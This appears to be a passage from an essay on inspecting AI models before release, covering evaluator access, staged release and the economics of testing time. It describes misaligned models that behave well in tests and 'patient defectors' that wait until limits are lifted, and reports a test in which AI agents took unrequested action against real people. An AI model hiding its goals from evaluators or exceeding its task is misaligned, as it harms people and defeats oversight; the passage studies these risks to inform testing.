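An honest partner has an incentive to make inspection easier. Kovařík and colleagues note that Bob might obscure his robot's design if he and Alice were adversaries, but might make the robot easier to understand if he wanted her trust. He could also supply a proof for her to check. His effort would then make her inspection more effective, and she might need to put in very little effort herself.

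Alice can also learn from a partner's refusal to be inspected. Suppose 90 of 100 possible partners are honest. Without any inspection, she expects to make $12,500 by investing with one chosen at random. Now suppose all ten dishonest partners refuse inspection, as do 18 honest ones who want to protect trade secrets. About 36% of those who refuse are dishonest, so she would lose about $19,600 on average by investing with one of them. She should turn them all down, which gives the 18 honest ones a strong reason to reconsider. If most honest partners refused, though, she would learn much less from a refusal.

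Leading AI companies have begun to open up in this way. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while reasoning), and shared private information about how it used and monitored those models. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported that Anthropic gave METR researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees have in October 2026.

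The company that agrees to the inspection is separate from the program that may be hiding something. A misaligned model can try to behave well in tests, but it can't stop its developer from handing over training records or logs of its past actions. The developer can therefore help the evaluator find out whether the model is hiding something, whereas a dishonest Bobble would never give Alice that kind of help.

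The developer may still have reasons to want a good result. The companies in METR's risk report approved which private information METR could publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, raises doubts about both the field's independence and the state of its science. More access wouldn't settle the doubts about the science, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

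A user or developer can also reduce L directly by trusting the model only partially or by keeping its actions reversible. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which can be undone, with sending it. If limits on what a model may do cut the possible damage from $10 billion to $100 million, they cut the expected loss from missed defectors by 99%, even with the same test. They may also reduce what a hider stands to gain, so both sides of the contest would spend less.

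Releasing a model in stages limits the damage if it misbehaves early. It works less well against a patient defector, which would behave well until the last limit was lifted, like the trust-based defectors in Han and colleagues' simulations. It also doesn't prevent harm before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally. It also argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught problems like a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because that incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates models itself, wants outside testers to work inside the companies throughout.

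### When there is no time to test

Delay can cost far more than the test itself. In the list of recent Anthropic Opus releases in *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 came out 42 days after Opus 4.7, and Opus 5.5 came out 60 days after Opus 5. METR had Opus 5.5 for 10 business days, or two calendar weeks, which is a third of the shorter gap and almost a quarter of the longer one.

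Suppose a model earns $1 billion over 60 days and its successor will replace it on a fixed date. Each day of delay would lose about $16.7 million, so delaying release by two weeks for testing would lose $233 million, while the team of 20 would cost $400,000. Testing can overlap with other preparations, which may make the delay much shorter or even zero.

The next table shows how delay limits testing. It assumes that each week of testing halves the share of defectors missed, that 1% of models are defectors, and that delay is the only cost of testing. The developer should stop testing when another week of delay would cost more than the damage it would prevent.

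| Possible damage (L) | Cost of a week's delay | Weeks of testing worth waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | 3 |
| $1 trillion | $10 million | 9 |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | 3 |
| $10 billion | $117 million | 0 |

If only the possible damage rises, the developer should test for nine weeks, which is longer than either of the gaps between Claude releases. If the cost of delay rises in proportion, the developer should still test for three weeks, but the remaining expected loss is 100 times larger. In the last row, where delay costs $16.7 million a day, even one week of testing isn't worthwhile, because it would prevent $50 million of expected damage but lose $117 million of profit. A developer that ignored damage to other people would stop testing sooner.

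More money can shorten some tests by paying for several teams to work at once. It can't shorten a test that has to follow a model through weeks of continuous work, and testers sometimes have to stop for reasons unrelated to money. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents with internet access took action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests while it tightened its controls, and couldn't resume most of its testing until around 1 October. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during the pause.

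Companies set many of these deadlines themselves and can move them. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training in 2026 to improve safety. Testing can also start earlier. METR designed its risk report to be repeated at regular intervals rather than for each release, so a public launch doesn't have to wait for it.

An AI agent that receives an urgent offer has less time to inspect the other party. It can inspect likely partners in advance and, when the offer arrives, check that they are still running the same programs. If a stranger makes an offer that expires within a second, the agent has to refuse it or risk only what it can bear to lose.
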